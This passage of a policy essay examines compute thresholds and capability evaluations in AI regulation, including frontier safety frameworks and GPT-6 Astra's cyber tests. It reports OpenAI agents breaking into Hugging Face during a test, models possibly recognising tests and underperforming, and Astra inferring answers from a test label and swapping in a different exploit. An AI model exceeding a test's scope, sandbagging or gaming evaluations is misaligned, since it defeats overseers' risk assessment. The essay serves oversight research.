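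For GPT-4.5, the benchmark method gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's *OpenAI compute spend* works from the hardware, and estimates that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At the speed and utilisation that the European Commission assumes for this chip, that comes to between 1.5 × 10^26 and 7 × 10^26 FLOP. The two methods therefore put the model on opposite sides of the American threshold. OpenAI knows the true figure, so the law can still work, but outsiders would struggle to notice if a developer wrongly treated its model as below the threshold.

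Reinforcement learning complicates the count further. Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that regulators count only pre-training compute, since fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent and rarely more than 14 percent. They acknowledged that improvements after pre-training could be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, but wanted capability evaluations to detect those gains. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, report that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero used only 3.75 percent as much compute as pre-training, but that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between two successive reasoning models, o1 and o3. Heim and Koessler's advice on counting is now outdated, and the EU and California were right to include reinforcement learning in the total.

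A legal total adds these operations to the pre-training ones at par, even though they can buy very different amounts of ability. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how a model's success rate R rises with reinforcement learning compute C, and fitted this curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling that the method approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. A curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run closely predicted the second half. This supports Heim and Koessler's view that compute is a useful guide in advance, at least for one method. But the ceiling varies with the method. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 percent on a set of mathematics problems, so two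 developers who use the same amount of compute can end up with noticeably different models.

Several strong open models are below one or both thresholds. Moonshot, a Chinese company, trained *Kimi K2* (2025) on 15.5 trillion tokens with 32 billion parameters active at a time, or about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek reports 49 billion active parameters and more than 32 trillion training tokens for DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026), which implies at least 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP before reinforcement learning and other later stages. If those stages added more than about 6 percent, the model is above the EU's threshold. These estimates use the 6 × P × D formula with active parameters only, a common approximation for mixture-of-experts models that leaves out some operations.

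Kimi K3, Moonshot's next major model, is a harder case for the American laws. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that at its launch in 2026 it ranked third on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, and first among open models. Its model card lists 104 billion active parameters. With that many, pre-training alone would need about 160 trillion tokens, ten times what Kimi K2 used, to reach the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. If Moonshot used 32 trillion, as DeepSeek did, pre-training would total about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the later stages would need four times as much compute as pre-training for the model to reach the threshold.

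| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Basis | EU threshold, 10^25 | American threshold, 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Hardware and time | Above | Below |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25, or 1.5 to 7 × 10^26 | Benchmarks, or hardware and time | Above | Unclear |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 (5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26) | Comparison with related models; speculative | Above | Unclear |
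| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Hardware, time and company statements | Above | Above |
| Kimi K2 | 3 × 10^24 | Parameters and tokens | Below | Below |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | At least 9.4 × 10^24 | Parameters and tokens, pre-training only | Unclear | Probably below |
| Kimi K3 | 2 × 10^25 if trained on 32 trillion tokens | Parameters and assumed tokens | Probably above | Probably below |

Kimi K3 ranks high enough on general benchmarks that a first filter should send it on for testing. That rank doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, so Kimi K3 is not necessarily a false negative.

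The leading developers still seem to be responsible for the very largest training runs. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest run known in 2026. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, informally estimates about 10^27 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model known as Spud. The estimate is an educated guess that multiplies a plausible number of chips by three months of running time. If it is roughly right, the largest runs are now so far above both thresholds that neither is likely to miss the most capable model of the day. The thresholds are much more likely to miss the models just behind it.

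### Inference compute and distillation

A developer or user can also get more out of a model after training by letting it reason longer, sampling many answers and keeping the best, or giving it tools and memory. These methods all use inference compute, the computation a trained model uses when it answers or acts, which no compute threshold in force counts. Samar Ansari's *Beyond Training* suggests that an ability that needs 10^26 training operations when a model answers in one pass might need only 10^24 when the model can use a lot of inference compute. These figures are illustrative, not experimental results.

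Unlike training compute, inference compute must be paid for at every use, which limits how much of it people can use. A small model that needs thousands of attempts to match a large one is less useful to an attacker with little money. But this protection is shrinking quickly. Epoch AI finds that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to late 2026, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

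Ansari rates twenty mechanisms for governing AI after training, by monitoring use, verifying what a company is running, and enforcing limits. For example, cloud companies could check their customers' identities and keep records, or inspect the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Fifteen mechanisms already have a commercial technical basis. The ratings rest mainly on one author's reading of evidence from four vendors, although a second rater gave the same rating to five of the seven mechanisms he checked.

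The mechanisms work best when the company running the model cooperates. Ansari finds none of them adequate against a capable state that runs its own models, and they mostly can't reach people who run open models on their own computers. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes on users' privacy, unlike counting a developer's operations. Inference-time rules could fill part of the gap for large commercial services, but a dangerous open model below the compute threshold would largely escape both those rules and the threshold.

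Distillation creates a different gap between counted compute and capability, because the EU's count leaves out the training of the parent model. DistilBERT, an early language model, kept 97 percent of its parent's capabilities with about 3 percent of the training compute. But as Anson Ho points out in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities without taking developers beyond what the best parent can do. Because the parent has to be trained first, a compute threshold can still give regulators an early look at a new ability, even if it does little to show who acquires that ability later.

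### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy, explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* why these two purposes diverge. She notes that the cost of training the best model of the day keeps rising, while the cost of matching any past level of performance falls rapidly. A government that wants to know how close developers are to human-level AI has a frontier target and can concentrate on the few largest training runs. With a fixed-capability target, such as stopping novices from making smallpox, the largest runs matter at first, but soon many more developers can reach the same level.

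Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps falling. Inspectors could begin by watching enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She thinks AI for biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure calls for fixed-capability targets, and that governments should use the time before such abilities spread to build defences.

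How much time they have depends on how fast the required compute falls. If a developer first reaches an ability with C₀ operations, and the compute needed falls by a factor r every year, then after t years it takes

C(t) = C₀ / r^t

Suppose the first model with a dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP to train, and the compute needed for that ability falls threefold a year. After one year a developer needs 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and after two years 1.1 × 10^25. About a month later, the compute needed falls below the EU's threshold of 10^25. The American threshold of 10^26 would cover only the first model with the ability, and only if that model used slightly more than 10^26 FLOP.

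Threefold a year is close to the lower estimates in the literature. The most recent review, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), includes an estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, that the compute needed in pre-training halved every 8.4 months, or fell about 2.7-fold a year. The highest of the review's estimates cited here is 3.22-fold a year, with a 90 percent interval from 1.54 to 6.75. It is only an indirect measure of training because it comes from the falling price of running open models at a fixed score on a science benchmark, adjusted for cheaper hardware.

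Other methods give much higher rates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many models on a common scale of ability and also looks for later models that matched earlier ones with less compute. Ho lists its main estimate as 6-fold a year and its direct comparisons as around 10-fold, though individual cases range from 2-fold to 400-fold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by Scher, whose proposed treaty appears above, considers only the model that reached each level with the least compute. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to superintelligence. Ho's own best guess, which he admits might change from one day to the next, is 10-fold, with an 80 percent range from 2-fold to 50-fold. His figure includes the later stages of training.

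| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source of the rate | Compute needed after two years (FLOP) | Time to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Illustration | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 3.22-fold (1.54 to 6.75) | *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 9.6 × 10^24 | 24 months (14 to 64) |
| 10-fold (2 to 50) | Ho | 10^24 | 12 months (7 to 40) |
| 60-fold | Scher | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

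The newest figure therefore barely changes the time in the first example, while Ho's broader figure halves it. Ho's rate seems more relevant to regulators, who care about any route to the ability, including distillation and training on data generated by stronger models. The 60-fold rate is best read as a warning about the fastest followers.

Small developers may also gain less than these averages imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares modern designs with older ones at different scales. An earlier study estimated that efficiency had risen 22,000-fold in about a decade, but these experiments suggest that the total gain at 10^16 FLOP may have been only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from better hardware. Most of the improvement came from a few changes that help large training runs far more than small ones. If this holds for today's models, the cost of training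 a model with a dangerous ability would fall sooner for well-funded followers than for someone with a single computer. But the largest of these experiments used about 10^18 FLOP, ten million times less than the EU's threshold, so applying the result to today's models is a long extrapolation.

### What raising or lowering the line changes

The errors a static compute threshold makes depend on what it is meant to capture. If it is meant to capture frontier models, it produces more and more false positives. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts a median of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with the number growing faster every year. Most of them will be well behind the best. If the threshold is meant to capture models with a particular ability, it produces more and more false negatives, because developers can reach that ability with less and less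 compute. One law can easily make both errors, so that its regulator spends time on large but unremarkable models while smaller ones with a dangerous ability go unexamined.

Raising the threshold reduces the first error and worsens the second. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year, so a threshold of 10^26 would have to rise to 2.5 × 10^27 in two years to keep pace with them. A threshold meant to track a fixed ability would have to fall to about 10^25 or 10^24 over the same period. The two thresholds would then be at least 200 times apart, and possibly 2,500, so no single number can track both the largest models and a fixed ability for long.

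Hooker proposes replacing the fixed compute threshold with one that adjusts automatically to a percentile of the models released each year, and combining compute with several measures of performance in a risk index. The percentile would keep the number of covered models from growing simply because the whole industry uses more compute. It would also remove some of the certainty that makes compute attractive, since a developer planning a run in January could not know what others would release by December. A regulator could avoid this by using the previous year's models. Even then, the threshold, like any frontier target, would gradually stop covering abilities that were still dangerous.

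Lowering the threshold catches some of the models that a static one would miss, but it also covers many harmless models and many smaller developers, which is tolerable only where the duties are light. A regulator could in theory adjust the threshold for efficiency, using what researchers call effective compute, but would have to choose a rate of improvement from estimates that range from twofold to sixtyfold a year. *Transformer* mentions a third option, included in some versions of SB 1047, of also covering models with abilities similar to those above the threshold. This would cover a model like Kimi K3, but somebody would first have to measure its abilities, so developers below the compute threshold could no longer tell before training whether the rule would apply to them.

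Lowering the threshold also stops working eventually. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes two stages. At first, developers train dangerous models below the threshold but still on large clusters that a government can monitor, so a lower threshold brings those models back into scope. Later, they can train them on small clusters that nobody monitors, or in the extreme case on a single consumer graphics chip, and lowering the threshold no longer helps.

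## How does a capability evaluation trigger an obligation?

Once developers can train a dangerous model with little compute, regulators have to test models to find out which ones need attention. Leading AI companies already attach duties to such tests in voluntary safety frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the nonprofit evaluator METR, lists twelve developers that have published such a framework and puts capability thresholds first among the elements the frameworks share.

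The frameworks consist largely of conditional promises, which Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, described as "if-then commitments" in a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment. If a model has ability X, its developer must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay development or release if they aren't ready. One of his examples is a model that could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. Its developer would have to make sure that ordinary users couldn't easily get that help. Such a promise requires little of a developer until the ability appears, so people who expect dangerous AI next year and people who doubt it will ever come can both agree to it. But somebody has to define X well enough to recognise it, and Y has to exist by the time a model has X.

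### From a threat to a test score

The biology tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, show how a developer derives an obligation from a threat.

OpenAI starts by describing a path to harm, in which someone without much training wants to create a known biological threat. Its working hypothesis is that lab skills are one of the main obstacles, especially troubleshooting and the practical know-how people learn at the bench. The company then defines a threshold by the ability that would remove this obstacle. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats.

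The most direct test of this is to watch novices do harmless lab work with and without the model. OpenAI has run such studies, but it also uses four sets of questions that are much quicker to repeat. Each set has an "indicative threshold" based on human experts' scores. For three sets, the threshold is roughly the score that only the best fifth of experts exceed, and for the tacit-knowledge test it is the score the experts' most common answers would get.

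| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols (108 questions) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge (60 questions) | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols (156 questions) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The next step is elicitation, the effort to draw out the model's best performance. OpenAI tried different prompts and supporting software, and still describes the results as a lower bound on what the model can do. Safety training complicates the measurement, because a model that refuses a question may well know the answer. OpenAI therefore counts refusals as correct answers. This changed one of the four results, since Astra passed the tacit-knowledge threshold only after the adjustment. SecureBio, the nonprofit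 that wrote the virology questions, excludes refused questions instead, and gave a pre-release version of Astra a score of 57.8 percent.

Counting refusals as correct also adds a safety margin, since the model would probably have got some of those questions wrong. A developer can add more margin by starting the duty before it is sure the model has reached the threshold. Astra scored above the line on three of four tests, and OpenAI treated it as High "precautionarily". OpenAI suspects that two of those tests have become too easy to be informative, and says further lab studies could change its mind.

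Some developers act before a model reaches a threshold. Google DeepMind (2025) says that it applies some safeguards at that stage. After its models improved from 27 to 76 percent on a hacking exercise between August and November 2025, OpenAI began to plan as though every new model might reach High in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

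OpenAI has a higher biology threshold, "Critical", for models that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole engineering process without people. Astra scored below the line on all four current tests for this level. OpenAI based those lines on internal discussion, outside expert advice and, for three of the tests, a survey of 14 experts, and admits that most were difficult to set. On one test, which involves predicting how well altered viral shells will package their genetic material, Astra scored 0.528 against a line of 0.600, so it would have crossed the line if the experts had suggested 0.5.

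OpenAI made the decision at every step. Outside specialists wrote some of the questions, advised on the thresholds and ran their own tests, but they had no vote on the result. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that an internal Safety Advisory Group may review such decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

### Three versions of the same threshold

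Anthropic and Google DeepMind have similar thresholds for biology. In the companies' 2025 wording, Anthropic's threshold applies to a model that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use a weapon. Google DeepMind's applies to a model that gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add "expected harm at severe scale".

Anthropic and OpenAI base their thresholds on what a model can help someone do, while Google DeepMind also considers how much harm would probably follow. Google DeepMind's threshold is therefore partly a risk threshold and has the estimation problems that Koessler and colleagues describe.

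The companies also describe the required safeguards differently. Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). An earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed it to release a model if the model was far enough below the thresholds that ASL-2 safeguards were sufficient, or if the stricter ASL-3 safeguards were in place and a follow-up assessment had confirmed that the model needed nothing more. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, an internal body at Google DeepMind must approve a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough, before broad release.

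All three companies judge for themselves whether their safeguards are good enough. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the 2025 version left it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" against misuse. The objection applies to much of the field, since even a precise threshold achieves little if a weak safeguard is acceptable once a model crosses it.

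Anthropic first activated ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model could give dangerous help with weapons, as it had with earlier models. It had not established that the model could do so, but under this approach uncertainty is enough to trigger the obligation. Anthropic added filters to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and protected the model's parameters more strictly against theft. A false positive would have led only to some extra security work and some wrongly blocked questions. The consequences would have been far worse if crossing the threshold had meant withholding the model altogether.

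According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised in its original policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In version 3.0 of the policy, released in February 2026, it stopped making this promise unconditionally. Anthropic had found the thresholds blurrier than it expected, regulation slow to arrive, and the highest levels of protection almost impossible for one company to achieve alone, according to a summary in MarketNews' *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). It now separates its own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry.

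Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current version, took effect in July. It provides for published risk reports, outside review and a safety roadmap, and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Anthropic has thus weakened the commitment that could have stopped its work, while taking on stricter duties to explain itself.

OpenAI had already made its commitments partly conditional on its rivals' behaviour. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the current version of its framework, it said that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The argument for such clauses is that a careful company that pauses alone may hand the lead to a careless one. However, they weaken the commitment under competitive pressure, when a company is most tempted to neglect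 safety. A law that binds every developer would largely remove the problem.

Google DeepMind mostly tightened its framework in the latest revision, version 3.1 of April 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the changes, welcomes a new set of "tracked" capability levels and a stricter security standard. But it calls the governance section thin and notes that the framework still depends on the company's own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

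### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI also has a Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which a model can reach in either of two ways. It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. Or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. In 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* said this level sounded "extremely high". Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* reports that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach it.

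On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. As with ASL-3, this uncertainty was enough to trigger the duties, which at the Critical level apply to the company's own use of a model, well before release. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began to monitor everything Astra did as an agent. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20 percent of the inference compute it monitors.

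OpenAI had another reason for caution that summer besides the threshold. In July, OpenAI agents other than Astra had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks afterward. It is therefore hard to say how much the threshold alone would have slowed the company down.

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100 percent on a public benchmark that involves writing exploits for known flaws, but it may have seen some of those flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process.

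The strongest evidence came from long trials in which OpenAI's experts supervised Astra but could not give it any ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break into a widely used browser. The experts then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. It also started from an ordinary user account on a hardened operating system and gained full control of the system within 12 hours.

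Tests by Irregular, an outside security company, had more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that neither model solved any of the hardest challenges. One browser and one operating system are also a small sample for a threshold that refers to "many" critical systems. The evidence clearly shows a large increase in ability, but whether Astra met the letter of the threshold is a matter of judgement, and OpenAI resolved the doubt in favour of more safeguards.

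OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after first saying that it could not rule out the Critical level. It had trained the model to refuse more harmful requests, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cybersecurity functions. In its tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of harmful requests, against 59 percent for Sol. So even the highest level in OpenAI's framework led to a delay and restricted access, and the company decided for itself when the safeguards were sufficient. In November it said it had held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

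### The UK institute's test

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published independent evidence on Astra from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated computer network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the network as that of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automated protection on its machines. The institute had not planted any route for an attacker to find.

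Each model started without login credentials on a machine connected to the network. To succeed, it had to obtain the password hash (a scrambled but reusable form of the password) of an administrator in the research section. It received this goal and no hints.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
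| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

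Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, which is reasonable in a test of ability but means the results don't show what ordinary users can do. No security team was watching the network, and one set of Windows protections was off for technical reasons. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models pose as machines inside the network and skip the first stage of the break-in. However, the models had no internet access, and the institute thinks better tools, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results.

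Zero Energy is most relevant to the second of OpenAI's two conditions for Critical, a new attack on a well-protected target carried out from only a broad goal. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that the institute considers the results to support the Critical rating. The support is only partial, because the condition refers to attacks from beginning to end and the Zero Energy attacks began with a head start. The institute plans to test future models from both outside and inside the network.

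Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could on their own compromise some British companies' networks, though it warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. It expects openly available models to have similar abilities during 2027. OpenAI's framework will not apply to other developers' models, so the safeguards that Astra's rating triggered can limit misuse of this ability only temporarily.

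### What the law makes binding

The companies wrote these frameworks voluntarily, and legislators then drew on them. California's SB 53, one of the three state laws that call for safety frameworks, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow one. In the framework, developers must explain which thresholds they use to decide whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and how they reduce that risk.

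The California law requires a developer to have a framework, follow it, and make no materially false statements about its compliance. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. But the developer chooses the thresholds, tests, safety margin and safeguards, and can change them as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law would therefore punish a company that secretly ignored a promise to pause, but not one that openly withdrew the promise beforehand, as Anthropic did.

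A company can also decide which of its promises to put in the legally required document. OpenAI wrote a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the baseline requirements of California's law and other frontier AI laws. It only partly overlaps with the voluntary Preparedness Framework, which contains the Critical threshold, so the duty to follow a published framework may not cover everything in the voluntary one. The duty also gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the legal document vague, since a precise commitment is easier to break.

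The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk. Signatories must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, they must define measurable tiers based on a model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They must also apply a safety margin, and must not go ahead with a model whose risk they find unacceptable.

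The developer still decides where each tier begins and how large the margin is, but the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks comes from the Act itself and applies whether or not a company signs the Code. The European Commission can therefore object that a company's safeguards are inadequate and fine it, even if the company has fully followed its own framework. California's law gives the state no comparable power to reject a weak threshold.

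Legislators could take more of these choices away from companies by writing thresholds and tests into law, but the tests go out of date quickly. When OpenAI assessed Astra, it retired the two tests it had used to decide whether a model was High in cybersecurity, because they had become too easy for the newest models. If a statute had named those tests, legislators would already need to amend it.

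## Can capability evaluations detect a threshold in time?

A capability trigger protects people only if a test reveals the ability before someone can misuse it. It can fire late, or never, if testers give the model too little time or if the model recognises the test and underperforms. It can also fire too early, because a high score on a set of questions doesn't prove that a model could help anyone do real damage.

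### How hard the testers try

A developer's test result is a lower bound on what its model can do, as *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues. The result depends on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and fine-tuning budget the developer uses to draw out the model's abilities, and someone with better software or more computing power may get more out of the same model. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), METR showed in 2024 that elicitation made much more difference than the model version on some tasks where a model acts over many steps.

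Limits on steps and time also affect what an evaluation can detect. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a test of hacking ability, allows 150 steps for attacks on websites and 500 for attacks that move through an internal network, and stops every task after two hours. Such limits control costs and ensure that all models are tested under the same conditions. But GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success on the UK institute's Zero Energy network took more than five hours, so a two-hour limit would have reduced its result from twelve successes in twelve attempts to zero.

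Different testers also reached different results with GPT-6 Astra. Irregular tested it without internet access and saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI gave it web access, the target's source code and up to 64 helper agents in the trials where it broke into a browser and an operating system. The targets also differed, so differences in testing effort may explain only part of the gap. Still, a regulator who had seen only Irregular's results might reasonably have placed Astra below the Critical threshold.

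The usual remedy is for evaluators to try as hard as a plausible attacker would to draw out a model's abilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 75 percent on this criterion. The developer had promised to match its effort to the resources of the attackers it worried about, but hadn't said what those resources were or how much compute it would spend on fine-tuning. *Restricting the Model* proposes that developers publish each score as a lower bound, along with the test conditions. Readers would then know what the developer tried, but not how much ability the tests missed.

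The gap can also grow after release, when people connect a model to new tools. In September 2026, less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI added an appendix to the model's safety report covering "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. A company that hosts its own model can retest it before launching such a product and restrict access if the results are bad, but no company can take back parameters it has published. *Restricting the Model* therefore calls for the most thorough elicitation of open models to happen before release.

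### Small gains and repeated attempts

Even a well-run test can miss the moment when a model crosses a threshold. Suppose a duty begins once a model can complete a 20-step cyberattack at least half the time. If the model succeeds at each step with probability q, and one failure ends the attempt, its chance of completing all n steps is

P = qⁿ

| Success at each step | Success on all 20 steps | Success on all 32 steps |
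|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 3% |
| 94% | 29% | 14% |
| 96% | 44% | 27% |
| 98% | 67% | 52% |

A model with 90 percent reliability per step completes a 20-step attack about 12 percent of the time and seems to be well below the threshold. If its successor reaches 98 percent reliability per step, it completes the attack about 67 percent of the time, and the threshold has been crossed between two rounds of testing. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, explain that steady progress can look like a sudden jump when only complete success counts.

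Something similar may have happened with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack designed by the UK AI Security Institute. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that an early version completed the attack in three of ten attempts and a newer version in six of ten. If all the steps were equally hard, per-step reliability would have needed to rise only from 96.3 to 98.4 percent. With so few attempts, though, luck could account for some of the difference.

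Testers can get an earlier warning by giving credit for partial progress. ExploitBench, one of the tests OpenAI used on Astra, checks for 16 separate signs of progress towards a working exploit. But partial scores can be a poor guide to how soon a model will complete a real task, because the steps aren't equally hard. A model might complete 19 steps easily and then take anywhere from a month to several years to complete the twentieth.

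The number of attempts can matter just as much. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 2 percent chance of solving a task on each attempt has an 18 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts and an 87 percent chance in 100. Two testers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model because one allowed more attempts. In one of Irregular's test suites, Astra solved nine of ten scenarios at least once, but its average success rate was 59 percent.

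A threshold should probably be based on the number of attempts an attacker could afford and check. At the $168 median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, 100 attempts would cost about $17,000. A hacker can usually see at once whether an exploit works, but someone with 100 different sets of laboratory instructions might need weeks to try each one. Zhao and Ren also distinguish between producing a correct answer and picking it out from the wrong ones.

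They also warn against applying the formula to an average. If a model always solves 2 percent of the tasks and never solves the rest, its average success rate is 2 percent, but repeated attempts don't help. Testers therefore need to report results for each task.

### Tests that no longer measure the danger

Tests also wear out as models improve. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 widely used text benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer reliably separate the best models and the scores are close to the highest yet observed. Their index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

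S = exp(−[(s₁ − s₅) / SE]²)

SE is the statistical uncertainty in the difference between the two scores, and an index near 1 means that the difference could easily be due to chance. If the scores are 90 and 86 percent on a benchmark with 400 questions, the index is about 0.86, which counts as high saturation. With 10,000 questions, it falls to 0.47 because the same difference is less likely to be due to chance.

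Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored at least 0.7 on the index. Akhtar and colleagues found that larger benchmarks held up better and that keeping the questions private made no clear difference. These findings are not enough to settle how to design a test for dangerous abilities. The index is calculated partly from benchmark size, so part of the measured benefit of size comes from the formula itself. Only four of the benchmarks were private, and most of the 60 measure general skills rather than dangerous abilities.

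A saturated test can still show that a model is above a low threshold, but not how far above or whether the model is close to the next one. Anthropic had this problem when it assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. Most of its tests of autonomy were saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In its original review, METR concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the finding of very low risk. Benzinga (2026) reports that by August 2026 Anthropic had become less confident that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, partly because its most concrete tests were saturating.

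Developers can replace outdated tests. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra's score fell from 100 percent on ExploitBench to 39.0 percent on OpenAI's rebuilt version. The old score probably overstated the model's skill. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. But the flaws in a rebuilt test soon become old too, so testers have to keep rebuilding it, and it is hard to measure progress by comparing scores from different versions.

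New questions don't help if the test measures the wrong thing. OpenAI retired a DNA design test because another AI model did the scoring, so a high score might have meant only that Astra had learned to copy that model's mistakes. It retired a protein test partly because some earlier versions of Astra had inferred from a label in the test's software that each question had only one right answer. The replacements use unpublished laboratory results, which is a clear improvement, but they are still proxies, and one concerns an ordinary, harmless human protein.

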